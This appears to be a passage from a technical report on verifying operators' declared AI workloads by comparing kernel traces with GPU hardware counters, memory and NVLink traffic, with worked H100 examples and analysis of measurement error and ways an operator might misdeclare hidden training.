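The formula 2*mkn gives the number of operations needed for the result, but tensor cores may perform more. If a matrix does not divide evenly into tiles, the last tiles extend past its edge, and the tensor cores still process them in full. In an example from NVIDIA, 0.39 percent more useful work pushes the output just over a tile boundary and increases the arithmetic performed by 50 percent. This padding usually matters much less for large matrices. Pedersen and colleagues found that on H100s and GB200s it averaged 2 to 3 percent for square matrices with sides of at least 4,096 that were multiples of 128. For other sizes above 4,096, the average was around 5 percent and the maximum about 12 percent. Below 512, padding could add more than 50 percent.

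For an ordinary dense multiplication, 2*mkn is a lower bound on the number of operations the tensor cores performed. The verifier can sometimes calculate the exact number by reading the tile size from the kernel's name. For example, in the name of NVIDIA's proprietary nvJet kernel `nvjet_sm90_hsh_256x160_64x4_2x1`, 256x160 is the tile size and 2x1 describes how the kernel groups its blocks. A 4,096-by-4,096 output needs 16 rows and 26 columns of these tiles, because 4,096 divided by 160 is 25.6. Padding the output to fill whole tiles makes it 1.6 percent larger and increases the operation count by the same proportion. Pedersen and colleagues used this method to predict the counts of nvJet kernels to within 1,000 operations in every case they tested. Two other kernel families, XMMA and CUTLASS, do not include all the necessary details in their names.

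Padding also makes the count depend somewhat on the hardware, since NVIDIA's library uses different tiles for different GPUs. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of neural networks on small Jetson computers, checks its operation counts with counters on an RTX 3090, because the Jetsons lack some of the counters it needs. It assumes the count is the same on any hardware. This is a reasonable approximation for large matrices, but a verifier should use reference measurements from the same GPU model where possible.

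An honest declaration can still give the wrong number format. NVIDIA's GEMM tutorial warns that Transformer Engine, the company's software for low-precision training, can silently switch from 4-bit numbers to 8-bit or 16-bit ones for layers that do not support 4-bit. Because the format affects the cycle count, a verifier should take it from the kernels that ran, not from the workload card.

Recomputation causes errors only in predictions based on the shortcut formula. To save memory, training software can discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. With full recomputation, a training step takes about four times as many operations as a forward pass, instead of three times as many. In a training run of an 8-billion-parameter model, Pedersen and colleagues found that the software reported 26 percent of peak arithmetic throughput while the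 counters indicated 34 percent. Including the recomputation raised the software's figure to 33 percent. A complete trace already includes the repeated kernels, so adding up its entries gives the right total.

Memory traffic is much harder to predict. The formula for the minimum bytes assumes that a kernel reads its inputs from DRAM and writes its output to DRAM, but small tensors may stay in the L2 cache between kernels. The H100's L2 cache holds 50 MB, according to NVIDIA's Hot Chips presentation. If a model has 16 GB of weights, the GPU has to read nearly all of them from DRAM on every pass, so the weights set a firm lower bound. The tensor shapes do not set an upper bound, because a kernel may read the same data several times. In the earlier forum example, the GPU read nine times as much data as the inputs contained. The trace does set an upper bound, because a kernel cannot move more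 data than the peak memory bandwidth multiplied by its duration.

Fused kernels can make a traffic prediction too high. If one kernel multiplies two matrices and then applies another function to the result, the intermediate values may never leave the SM. Adding the minimum traffic of the two operations would then count a write and a read that did not happen. The verifier should count only the tensors that enter or leave the fused kernel. If the kernel's name is just a generated label, the verifier may need the compiler's records to identify those tensors.

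For NVLink, the shapes determine how much data the GPUs exchange, but the number of bytes on the link also depends on the protocol. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes three protocols in NVIDIA's library for collective operations. The Simple protocol sends large blocks of data. LL adds a 4-byte flag to every 4 bytes of data, which doubles the traffic, and LL128 adds 8 bytes of flags to every 120 bytes of data, which increases it by about 7 percent. The library chooses a protocol at run time, typically Simple for large messages and LL or LL128 for small ones. Unless the operator records or fixes this choice, the verifier can only predict a range of byte counts.

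The switches that connect the GPUs can also reduce the traffic. NVIDIA's third-generation NVSwitch can add tensors itself, and it can copy data from one GPU to all the others, so the sender transmits it only once. NVIDIA estimates that performing collectives in the network halves the data transferred. With these features, a GPU may send and receive different numbers of bytes, and the ring formulas can overestimate the traffic.

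### An 8-billion-parameter model on eight H100s

The following example uses a model with 8 billion parameters in BF16, a 16-bit format, so its weights take up 16 GB. It has 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096, similar to Llama-3.1-8B. The server has eight H100s connected by NVLink, each with a peak of 989 TFLOPS and 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations assume that a forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token and that the tensor cores run at their maximum clock, with no padding or recomputation. They leave out the arithmetic in attention, which relates tokens to each other. They also leave out the KV cache, which stores attention data about earlier tokens for later decode steps.

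For decode, suppose each GPU has its own copy of the model and handles 64 requests at once. One step produces a token for each request, which takes 2 × 8 billion × 64, or about 1.0 × 10¹², operations and requires reading all 16 GB of weights. The intensity is 64 operations per byte, far below 295, so decode is memory-bound. Reading the weights takes at least 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes only 1.0 millisecond of tensor-core time, so tensor activity can be at most about 0.22. At NVIDIA's practical maximum DRAM activity of about 0.8, the step would take 6.0 milliseconds and tensor activity would be about 0.17.

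This limit depends heavily on the assumptions:

- At 1,352 MHz, the same arithmetic would take up more of the available cycles, raising the limit to 0.29.
- If the kernels used tiles with room for 128 requests, half of each tile would be padding and the limit at full clock speed would be 0.43.
- The KV cache has the opposite effect. With eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each, as in Llama-3.1-8B, it takes up about 131 kB per token. If each request had 2,000 tokens of context, the GPU would have to read another 17 GB per step, and tensor activity could only reach about 0.11.

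A prefill of 8,192 tokens on one GPU requires 2 × 8 billion × 8,192, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴, operations. These take at least 0.13 seconds, while reading the weights once takes 4.8 milliseconds, so prefill is compute-bound. Attention adds about 13 percent to the operation count if the tokens form a single prompt, but about 3 percent if they form four prompts of 2,048 tokens each. A verifier predicting tensor activity to within a few percent would therefore need the length of each prompt as well as the total number of tokens.

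A training step on 8,192 tokens per GPU takes three times as many operations as a forward pass, or 3.9 × 10¹⁴, which take at least 0.40 seconds. If the trace shows that the step took one second, the predicted tensor activity is 0.40 at 1,830 MHz and 0.54 at 1,352 MHz. Full recomputation would increase the number of operations to 5.2 × 10¹⁴.

### Memory traffic in the optimizer and decode

Training also needs memory for the optimizer. Adam, a widely used one, keeps two running averages for each parameter. If the software stores both averages and a copy of each parameter as 32-bit numbers, they take up 12 bytes per parameter, or 96 GB for the whole model, which is more than the 80 GB of memory on an H100. The example therefore uses fully sharded training, where each GPU stores and updates one eighth of the parameters.

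To update the 1 billion parameters it holds, a GPU reads each one's gradient, 32-bit weight and two averages. At four bytes per value, the reads total 16 GB. The GPU then writes back the new weight and averages, plus a two-byte copy of the weight for the next forward pass, which total 14 GB. The read total assumes that the software has already converted the gradients to 32 bits. If the update used 16-bit gradients directly, the GPU would read 14 GB.

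Reads and writes are therefore almost equal during the update, while in decode the GPU reads 16 GB of weights and writes only about 8 MB of new KV cache entries, plus small intermediate results that can mostly stay in the L2 cache. DCGM's combined DRAM field would show very little about the update, which takes about 9 milliseconds at peak bandwidth and adds less than 0.01 to the average over a second.

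### NVLink traffic in training and prefill

In the fully sharded training step, each GPU sends 7/8 of the 16 GB of weights, or 14 GB, in each of the two all-gathers. It sends another 14 GB in the reduce-scatter if the gradients are in BF16, for a total of 42 GB. Exchanging the gradients as 32-bit numbers would raise the total to 56 GB. If the switch copied the weights to all GPUs and added up the gradients, each GPU might send about 20 GB and receive about 30 GB.

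Inference can also cause heavy NVLink traffic. Suppose the operator uses tensor parallelism to divide the 8,192-token prefill among all eight GPUs, with two all-reduces per layer. Each all-reduce combines a tensor of 8,192 × 4,096 two-byte numbers, or 67 MB. Each GPU sends about 7.5 GB over the 64 all-reduces, according to the ring formula.

| Work | Operations per GPU | Minimum time for the arithmetic | NVLink bytes sent per GPU | NVLink bytes per million operations |
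|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode step, 64 requests per GPU | 1.0 × 10¹² | 1.0 ms | 0 | 0 |
| Prefill of 8,192 tokens on one GPU | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 130 ms | 0 | 0 |
| The same prefill divided among eight GPUs | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 17 ms | 7.5 GB | 460 |
| Training step, 8,192 tokens per GPU | 3.9 × 10¹⁴ | 400 ms | 42 GB | 110 |

The divided prefill sends less data in total than the training step, but more than four times as much per operation. A verifier who took high NVLink traffic as a sign of training could therefore wrongly suspect an honest inference provider. The gap would widen with more training tokens per step. If each GPU processed 32,768 tokens in a single pass, it would still send 42 GB but do four times as much arithmetic, so its traffic would fall to about 27 bytes per million operations. In the divided prefill, data and arithmetic both grow in proportion to the token count, so the ratio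 would stay at about 460 bytes per million operations.

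## What matching counters rule out and what they leave open

The cross-check tests whether the work declared in a trace could have produced the counter readings. Readings outside the predicted ranges are evidence against the trace. A trace that passes may still be false, because other work could usually have produced the same readings.

### CounterPoint's test on an Intel processor

Computer architects use a similar test to study chips whose designs are secret. In *CounterPoint*, Lindsay, Trippel and colleagues (2026) present software that takes an expert's model of part of a processor and works out which combinations of counter values the model allows. The software then checks whether real readings could be among them. They used it to study how Intel's Haswell CPUs translate memory addresses.

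Programs use virtual addresses, which the CPU has to convert into physical locations in memory. It keeps recent conversions in a small store. If the one it needs is missing, the CPU looks it up in a table with four levels, a process known as a page walk. Another cache, the PDE cache, lets the walk skip the upper levels of the table. Researchers commonly assumed that the CPU checks this cache exactly once per walk, which would mean that the cache can't miss more often than walks occur:

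*PDE cache misses ≤ page walks*

In the model behind this inequality, an operation that needs a walk can take one of two paths. If it finds its entry in the PDE cache, it adds 1 to the count of walks and nothing to the count of misses, or (1, 0). If it doesn't, it adds 1 to both, or (1, 1). Any readings that the model allows must therefore have the form

*(walks, misses) = a × (1, 0) + b × (1, 1)*

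where *a* and *b* are the numbers of operations that took each path. Suppose the counters show 1,000 walks and 1,200 misses. Then *b* would have to be 1,200 and *a* would have to be −200, which is impossible. On a graph, the allowed combinations fill a wedge, which Lindsay and colleagues call the model cone. Each extra counter adds a dimension to the cone.

Real readings are noisy, partly because the CPU can record only four to eight kinds of event at a time and has to alternate between them. CounterPoint therefore replaces each set of readings with a confidence region, a range of values that should contain the true ones with 99 percent confidence. It then uses linear programming to check whether the region and the cone overlap. If they don't, the readings rule out the model at that confidence level.

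The Haswell readings violated the inequality, probably because the CPU checks the PDE cache before it starts a walk, and some requests then stop or merge with another walk to the same address. This adds a third path, (0, 1), and makes the example readings possible, as 1,000 × (1, 1) + 200 × (0, 1).

A model that fits the readings can still be wrong. In the extended version of the paper, Lindsay and colleagues tested 18 variants of a mechanism that fetches address translations before a program needs them. Twelve fitted all the data, and the researchers had to choose among them by reasoning about how their test programs behaved.

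### From processor models to kernel traces

Lindsay and colleagues tested CounterPoint only on a CPU and left accelerators such as GPUs to future work. They do not discuss declarations by an operator, so applying the method to kernel traces extends their work in a way they have not tested.

In this extension, kernels replace paths, and each kernel adds its share to the counters. The numbers *a* and *b* are unknown in CounterPoint, but a trace lists every kernel, so the verifier knows how many times each one supposedly ran. This makes the test much stricter, because the feasible set of a trace limits the amounts in the counters as well as the ratios between them. A cone limits only the ratios, since doubling *a* and *b* gives another point inside it.

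Architects know which programs they ran, so they treat a mismatch as evidence against their model of the chip. A verifier relies on its model of the chip to check the operator's account of what ran, but an error in either could cause a mismatch. The PDE cache inequality was wrong even though it was a common assumption about a much-studied processor. A verifier could easily make a similar mistake about a new GPU, so it should test its predictions on known workloads before using them to accuse an operator.

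### The argument against a trace

The case for rejecting a trace has three premises:

1. The listed kernels, run as described, would produce counter values within a known range.
2. The readings are true.
3. The GPU ran the listed kernels and nothing else.

If the operator's claim about what ran is true, and the expected range and the counter readings are both accurate, the readings must fall within the range. If they fall outside it, at least one of these three premises is false. To conclude that the operator's claim is false, the verifier needs separate grounds for trusting the range and the readings.

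One objection to the range is that a kernel's resource use may not be definite enough. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured decode on an A100 with batches of 1 to 32 requests. Padding made the tensor cores perform up to 64 times as many operations as the result required. If the same factor applied to the earlier 8-billion-parameter model on an H100 serving one request at a time, the highest possible tensor activity would rise from about 0.003 to 0.2. A verifier who had to allow for that whole range could miss hidden work that took up a fifth of the tensor cores' time.

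Knowing how the kernels divide their matrices into tiles narrows the range considerably. Karfakis and colleagues' software calculates the tiling from a description of the workload and the chip, and also models the caches. Its predictions of matrix operations and memory traffic differed from the counters by an average of 3.3 percent over 99 runs on A100s and 6.6 percent over 52 runs on H100s. The runs covered prefill, decode and training. Karfakis and colleagues measured single steps with Nsight Compute on software they had set up themselves, so errors in a working data centre would probably be larger.

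A verifier could instead find the range by measuring the declared work on a real GPU, but the operator must not be able to influence that measurement. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that learned what permitted work looks like from a recording of a GPU's electric current. If the operator ran training during the recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without raising an alarm on declared work. An incomplete recording was much easier to notice, and when the recording contained no idle periods, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the declared idle time.

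The readings may also be false, since an operator with full control of the machine could alter them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that preventing this would require tamper-resistant ways of reading the counters and attested monitoring firmware, neither of which exists yet.

Even an honest operator may wrongly claim that nothing else ran, because it forgot to list something. For example, engineers may check their monitoring with NVIDIA's load generator, which could look like hidden training if the trace omits it. Operators can fix this by logging such tests. An operator who leaves out some work and lists other work that never ran is harder to deal with.

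### Excess and shortfall

For one counter over one interval, the relationship is:

*reading = declared − skipped + hidden*

Here *declared* is the prediction for everything in the trace, *skipped* is the part of it that never ran, and *hidden* is the work that the trace omits. A reading above the feasible set points to undeclared work, and one below it points to an inflated trace. Both conclusions depend on the range and the readings being right, and each kind of mismatch has innocent explanations that the verifier should check first:

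| Mismatch | What it suggests | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor activity too high | Undeclared matrix work | More padding or a lower clock than assumed |
| Tensor activity too low | Listed matrix work never ran, or was smaller | A faster number format, or small products computed on the SMs' ordinary units |
| DRAM activity too high | Undeclared work of any kind | Kernels reread data that had left the cache |
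| NVLink traffic too high | An undeclared exchange between GPUs | A protocol that adds more flags to the data |
| NVLink traffic too low | Listed exchanges never happened | Switches that add up tensors themselves |

The verifier in Scher and Thiergart's proposal looks for unaccounted chip-hours, so an operator might inflate a trace to make its chips look too busy to have been used for a violation.

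The equation also shows the main weakness of a match, which is that it limits only the difference between *skipped* and *hidden*. If the two are equal but not zero, the reading agrees with the trace even though the trace lists work that didn't run and omits work that did. In their analysis of power measurements, Kimpson and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the declared computation ran, which they say other methods would have to confirm. Hidden work can then only add to the total, so only a high reading is suspicious. A verifier using counters could make the same assumption if it had separate evidence that the declared work ran, for example from rerunning a sample of it. *Skipped* would then be close to zero, and hidden work would have to fit within the width of the feasible set.

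### Training declared as prefill

Swapping one kind of work for another is a particular concern with training, because it uses the same kind of arithmetic as prefill. By the earlier shortcut for a model with *P* parameters, training on *T* tokens takes as many operations as prefill of 3*T* tokens:

*6PT = 2P × 3T*

In the earlier example, a training step on 8,192 tokens per GPU takes 3.9 × 10¹⁴ operations, the same number as prefill of 24,576 tokens. If an operator ran the training step but declared the prefill, the predicted and measured tensor activity would agree.

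The ratio can be lower or higher than three. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) counts only one matrix product in the backward pass for a layer whose weights are frozen, because those weights need no gradient. Fine-tuning a mostly frozen model can therefore take closer to twice as many operations as a forward pass. Some optimizers raise the ratio by doing matrix multiplications of their own. The one in *Truncate or Not?* (2026) runs five rounds of them on each weight matrix at every update. These differences don't help the verifier much, because some amount of prefill can match any operation count.

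Prompt lengths narrow the options a little, because the number of operations attention takes grows with the square of the length. Three prompts of 8,192 tokens would take as many operations as a training step on one sequence of that length, but a single prompt of 24,576 tokens would take about a quarter more.

Other measurements differ between the two workloads. The table compares the training step with two kinds of prefill on the same eight H100s, using the earlier assumptions:

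| | Training step | Prefill, one copy of the model per GPU | Prefill divided among eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per GPU | 3.9 × 10¹⁴ | 3.9 × 10¹⁴ | 3.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| NVLink bytes sent per GPU | 42 GB | 0 | 180 GB |
| Optimizer writes per GPU | 14 GB | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt tokens processed by the server | 0 | 196,608 | 196,608 |

NVLink traffic would expose the false declaration if the operator had declared either of these forms of prefill. If the operator had declared a copy of the model on each GPU, 42 GB of traffic would be unexplained, and if it had declared the model divided among all eight, 138 GB would be missing. But an operator can divide a model in other ways, some of which produce traffic between these extremes. Training can also produce less NVLink traffic if each step covers more tokens, and training on a single GPU needs none. The test therefore works best when the verifier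 knows independently how the operator's inference software divides the model.

The volume of DRAM writes is a weak sign of an optimizer update, because prefill also writes a lot of data. With 24,576 tokens, each layer produces several tensors of about 0.2 GB, each four times the size of the H100's L2 cache. If each layer wrote the equivalent of ten such tensors to DRAM, the 32 layers would write about 64 GB, compared with the optimizer's 14 GB. The update is distinguishable by about 9 milliseconds of heavy memory traffic, split almost equally between reads and writes, while the tensor cores are nearly idle, at least with Adam. DCGM's averages would hide this pattern, so the verifier would need a developer tool to see it.

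A verifier would also need to know how an optimizer step affects the counters on the chip in question. *Chopper* (2025), which pairs PyTorch traces with hardware counters on AMD GPUs, describes measuring the same training job with and without an optimizer step. A verifier could use the same comparison to isolate that effect.

A record of tokens served would be stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on the GPU. If the server completed one of these training steps every second for a day, the operator would have to account for about 17 billion prompt tokens that no customer had sent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that could provide such a record, though nobody has yet tested the full design. The device would sit on every connection between a data centre and the outside world and compute a hash of the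 traffic, a short code that changes if the data changes. The verifier would receive only the hashes, but could later require the operator to produce the matching data for a check in a secure facility.

A traffic record shows that prompts arrived but doesn't show that the GPUs processed them. The replies are evidence that they did, because the right reply depends on the whole prompt and is hard to produce without running the model. *DiFR* (2025) found that over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly when a verifier reran the same requests. Checking a random sample of replies this way can therefore provide good evidence that the declared inference took place, which the verifier needs in order to treat *skipped* as close to zero.

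The record also has gaps. Servers often store their results for the beginnings of prompts and reuse them, so they may process fewer tokens than they receive. Operators also run inference for internal purposes, such as generating training data, and those prompts and replies may never cross the data centre's boundary. An operator could falsely declare hidden training as internal inference, so the verifier would need the prompts and replies from internal inference as well.

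### Totals, kernel names and order

Pedersen and colleagues need only the total number of operations, so their method can calculate it from tensor activity for any workload but can't identify which workload ran.

Suppose a trace lists 1,000 multiplications of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in one second. If the GPU had instead run 125 multiplications of 8,192-by-8,192 matrices, tensor activity would be the same apart from small differences in padding, because each larger multiplication takes eight times as many operations. Tensor activity would also be the same if the operator had given every kernel a false name or listed the kernels in reverse order, because a sum doesn't depend on the names or order of its parts.

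DRAM traffic depends slightly on order, because a kernel may reuse data that the previous kernel left in the cache. When Karfakis and colleagues treated the cache as empty at the start of every kernel, their average error in predicting DRAM traffic on A100s doubled from 5.3 to 10.6 percent. The effect matters for prediction, but it provides far too little information to recover the order of thousands of kernels.

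The order of work over longer periods is easier to check because each reading covers its own interval. The operator can't explain a busy second at midnight with work that the trace places at noon. Shorter intervals give the operator less freedom to rearrange the trace, although even a 100-millisecond interval may contain hundreds of kernels.

### Using several counters together

The example with larger matrices shows how a second counter helps. If each multiplication has to read its inputs from DRAM, the 1,000 smaller ones move at least 101 GB of data and the 125 larger ones at least half that. A DRAM reading of 60 GB would then rule out the smaller ones. A reading of 150 GB would fit either, since kernels can read the same data more than once.

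Even when each reading looks normal, the combination may be impossible. Suppose reference runs of an inference service gave these values:

| Phase | Tensor activity | DRAM activity |
|---|---|---|
| Decode | 0.17 | 0.8 |
| Prefill | 0.9 | 0.2 |

If the trace shows that a GPU alternated between these two phases, with some idle time, then tensor activity could be anything up to 0.9 and DRAM activity anything up to 0.8. Either counter could read 0.7 on its own, but for both to read 0.7, the GPU would have had to spend 71 percent of the second on decode and 64 percent on prefill, which adds up to more than a second. The calculation has the same form as CounterPoint's, with shares of time in place of *a* and *b*. It would give a false alarm if the server combined prefill and decode in the same kernels, as some do, so the reference runs have to cover the way the service works in practice.

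Lindsay and colleagues give an example in which leaving out one counter hides a violation. In their model, completed page walks can't outnumber started ones, and every finished operation that needed a walk must have had its own completed walk. If the counters show 100 walks started, 80 completed and 90 finished operations that needed a walk, the model is wrong, because those operations would require at least 90 completed walks. Without the count of completed walks, the other two counts would fit the model. Replacing that counter with the one for PDE cache misses would not reveal the violation either, so the choice of counters matters as well as the number.

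Counters also tend to rise and fall together, which makes a joint test more sensitive. When Lindsay and colleagues accounted for these correlations in their confidence regions, they detected over 24 percent more violations than when they treated the counters as independent. A substituted workload has to match every counter at once, so hidden training would have to use about the same tensor cycles, DRAM traffic and NVLink traffic as the inference it replaced, in every interval.

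### Committing to the trace before seeing the readings

An operator who has already seen the counter readings can write a trace to fit them. A second of GPU work may involve thousands of kernels, but the verifier has perhaps a dozen averages for that second, so many different lists of kernels would match them.

A match is stronger evidence when false traces rarely pass. Suppose a true trace passes 99 percent of the time, and a false one written without knowledge of the readings passes 10 percent of the time. A match then multiplies the odds that the trace is true by about ten. If the operator can adjust a false trace until it fits the readings, it will pass almost as often as a true one, and a match will leave the odds nearly unchanged.

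The operator can use a cryptographic commitment to show that it didn't alter the trace to fit the counter readings. It sends the verifier a hash of the trace before the readings are available and hands over the trace itself later. If the verifier recomputes the hash and gets the same value, the operator hasn't changed the trace since sending the hash. Cankaya and colleagues' device uses the same principle to generate random numbers that neither side can control. Each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two. If one side could see the other's number first, it could choose its own to get whatever result it wanted.

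A commitment can also protect commercial secrets. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026), a paper on verifiable bills for AI services, uses proofs to show that a committed record meets a stated condition without revealing the record. In principle, an operator could use such a proof to show that its trace is consistent with the readings while keeping the model's layer sizes secret. Proving this for months of kernel records would probably take a lot of computation.

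When an operator should commit to its trace depends on the work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes declaring a whole computation upfront from declaring it operation by operation. An operator could declare a planned training run upfront, but a company serving customers doesn't know what requests will arrive, so it would have to commit to its trace in short pieces as it goes. Frequent commitments leave it less time to fit a false trace to its counters, but some opportunity remains because it can usually read them within a second or so.

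A commitment also does not stop the operator from predicting the readings. An operator planning a hidden training run knows what the GPUs will do and could measure the readings in a rehearsal. This is another reason to combine the counters with a traffic record, because a false trace would then have to agree with both the counter readings, which depend on the hidden run, and the record of requests, which depends on customers.

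Once the operator has committed to the trace, the verifier can pick parts of it at random to check more closely, for example by rerunning the listed kernels. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 percent of records are false, checking 3,200 at random has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are in total.

The verifier too should decide in advance how much padding to allow for, which NVLink protocol to assume and how large a mismatch to tolerate. If it made these choices after seeing the readings, it could make almost any trace pass or fail, and an honest operator would have little reason to accept the result.

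## How large a mismatch the counters can detect

To set a tolerance, the verifier needs to know how far counter readings stray from predictions when the operator is honest. Part of that error shrinks as readings accumulate, and the rest determines how much undeclared work could go unnoticed.

### Random error and bias

Random error makes some readings too high and others too low, so it mostly cancels out in an average. If single readings have a standard deviation of σ (roughly their typical distance from the true value) and their errors are independent, the average of *n* readings has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*. Bias shifts every reading in the same direction, so averaging doesn't reduce it.

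The GPU's clock is one source of random error, because DCGM reports tensor activity as a true average over the interval but clock speed at a single instant. Pedersen and colleagues ran matrix multiplications on a GB200 for 50 minutes at about 55 percent of its peak, taking readings every second. They then checked how much their estimate of arithmetic throughput changed when they kept only some of the readings. With one reading every 30 seconds, the estimate stayed within 0.22 percentage points of the full-data result at 95 percent confidence, and with one every five seconds it stayed within 0.07 points. Taking six times as many readings should reduce random error by a factor of about 2.4, and here it fell by a factor of about three.

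The same study also found that estimates from the counters were biased. On an H100 running 500 16-bit multiplications of random sizes, they differed from the useful arithmetic by an average of 1.90 points and were nearly always too high. Padding caused most of this error, and correcting for it reduced the average to 0.06 points. On a GB200, the correction reduced the average error only from 1.08 to 1.04 points. The estimates there were consistently about one point too low, which Pedersen and colleagues tentatively attribute to the overhead of sampling the counters 10,000 times a second.

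Real workloads contain both kinds of error. In a 30-day training run on 6,144 GPUs, the correlation between the counters and the software's own throughput figures was 0.72 from moment to moment. It rose to 0.98 when Pedersen and colleagues averaged the readings over each of the run's 174 jobs, because much of the noise cancelled out. But a high correlation doesn't rule out bias, since counters that read 20 percent too high on every job would still correlate perfectly with the true values.

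Matching averages can also hide differences on individual jobs. Across 608 other training jobs, mean throughput was 25.0 percent of peak according to the counters and 25.1 percent according to the software, but the two differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points on individual jobs. For the 48 jobs that used 16 GPUs, the difference averaged 12.2 points and varied little, which suggests a shared bias. Two mistakes in the software's formulas affected 82 jobs, but even without those, about one job in six differed by more than 10 points. A verifier with a full trace should do better than these formulas, but it still needs to compare individual jobs as well as totals.

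### Tests against known activity

The counts on the chip seem to be nearly exact. *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a profiler that recovers each SM's counts before NVIDIA's software combines them. On an H20, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, the counts of active cycles differed from known activity by a median of 0.0 percent and a maximum of 0.2 percent. The researchers also used the separate counts to recalculate about 73,000 of NVIDIA's combined metrics for the SMs and their caches, and all matched exactly.

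Larger errors can arise when someone interprets the combined figures. Wassermann and colleagues compared GPM with Nsight Compute on a chemistry program and several benchmarks, each running on one GPU:

| Metric | Average difference, raw | Average difference, corrected for clock changes and idle time |
|---|---|---|
| SM activity | 28.35 points | 2.31 points |
| Occupancy | 8.74 points | 0.95 points |

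Most of the raw difference arose because GPM's figure includes idle cycles and the corrected figure doesn't, so longer monitoring would not have removed it. The remaining 2.31 points are still a lot for a verifier, because they are about 6 percent of a 40 percent reading. Wassermann and colleagues consider one reading a minute sufficient for two-hour jobs that are idle at most a fifth of the time. An inference service with little traffic at night might not meet that condition.

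A verifier can look for such problems by running programs with predictable counts. Zhang and Shcherbakov (2020) did this in *DELTA* for the cache and memory counters on AMD GPUs. Their program steps through a list in memory, and the list's length and the step size determine how often the program should miss the cache. A list of 4,096 four-byte numbers exactly filled a 16 KB cache, so the program should have had no misses after the first pass. Adding one number caused new misses, as expected. A verifier could test tensor activity counters the same way, using matrices of known size, and repeat the test after every driver update.

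NVML's power readings, which a verifier might compare with the counters, have their own errors. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and found an error of ±5 percent, rather than the ±5 watts given in NVIDIA's documentation. On a GPU drawing 700 watts, 5 percent is 35 watts. On A100s and H100s, the readings covered only a quarter of the running time, and repeated runs of the same kernel on an A100 gave readings from 80 to 200 watts. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that on an RTX 4000 Ada, NVML's instantaneous readings agreed reasonably well with an external sensor, but its older averaged reading was far too coarse for a single kernel. The A100's energy counter has no published accuracy, so Kimpson and colleagues use ±5 percent as a working tolerance.

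### Counting in turns

A GPU can't always count every metric at once, so DCGM may have to alternate between groups of metrics (multiplexing). Suppose tensor activity is 0.9 in the first half of a second and 0.1 in the second half. The true average is 0.5, but if DCGM measured tensor activity only in the first half, it would report 0.9. Over many seconds such random errors should cancel, but they become a bias if the workload repeats in step with DCGM's switching.

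The conflicts depend on the GPU model. According to NVIDIA, a V100 can't measure tensor activity together with SM activity or occupancy, while a T4 can. The T4 can measure ten of the twelve main profiling fields at once, and only the FP64 and FP16 fields need multiplexing. A verifier should therefore list the conflicts for each GPU model and, where possible, choose fields that don't need multiplexing.

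Frequent polling makes the problem worse. NVIDIA warns that DCGM can then return zeros while it is still working through the metric groups, so a zero for tensor activity could mean either that the tensor cores were idle or that DCGM had not measured them yet. If the verifier counted zeros from missing measurements as real readings, they would lower the average and could hide undeclared work. Less frequent polling avoids this, but Pedersen and colleagues found that DCGM averages tensor activity over at most 30 seconds, so the polling interval should not exceed that.

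Multiplexing can cause large errors on CPUs. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *BayesPerf*, report an average error of 58 percent on an Intel processor when 35 kinds of event shared the counters, compared with measuring four at a time. Their software corrects the readings using known relationships between events, such as the one between cache misses and memory traffic. It reduced the average error from 40.1 to 7.6 percent.

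Lindsay and colleagues measured how multiplexing noise affects a consistency test. One rule in their model of Intel's Haswell processor is that finished operations that needed a page walk can't outnumber completed walks. The readings became noisier as they turned on more counters, and with 19 active they could no longer establish a violation with 99 percent confidence. An additional counter can expose an inconsistency that the others miss, but if it has to share hardware with them, it makes all of their readings less certain.

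### Gaps and blank values

DCGM publishes blank values when engineers pause it to use a developer tool such as Nsight Compute. NVIDIA notes that a pause affects everything the monitoring service on that server manages, so an engineer who profiles one GPU in an eight-GPU server could blank the readings of all eight. Blanks can also appear without a pause. NVIDIA's *DCGM Release Notes* list a known issue in which some metrics read "N/A" for some intervals while a program is using the GPU.

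Gaps have innocent causes, so a verifier can't treat each one as a violation. But it can't ignore them or fill them with the average of the surrounding readings either, because the record contains no evidence that the GPU kept doing the same work. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would require approval for training runs starting at 10²² operations. A fleet of 10,000 H100s running at full speed can perform that many in about 17 minutes, or about 0.01 percent of 90 days.

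An operator should therefore have to explain each gap, for example with a log of the profiling session that caused it. Running totals of tensor-active cycles, where available, show how much matrix work happened in the gap. Without them, the verifier should assume that the GPU could have worked at its peak for the whole gap, and add that amount to the unaccounted work. The verifier should also check whether gaps are more common on some GPUs or at certain times of day than ordinary profiling would explain.

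### Warnings from computer security

Security researchers have tried for years to detect malicious software with CPU counters. *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security*, by Das, Werner and colleagues (2019), criticised much of this work. *A Tale of Unrealized Hope* (2023) summarises two of the problems they raised. One is non-determinism, meaning that some counts, such as cache misses, vary between runs of the same program. The other is contamination, which happens because the counters record events regardless of which program caused them, so other programs can distort the readings. Both are serious for malware detectors, which often rely on small differences between counts.

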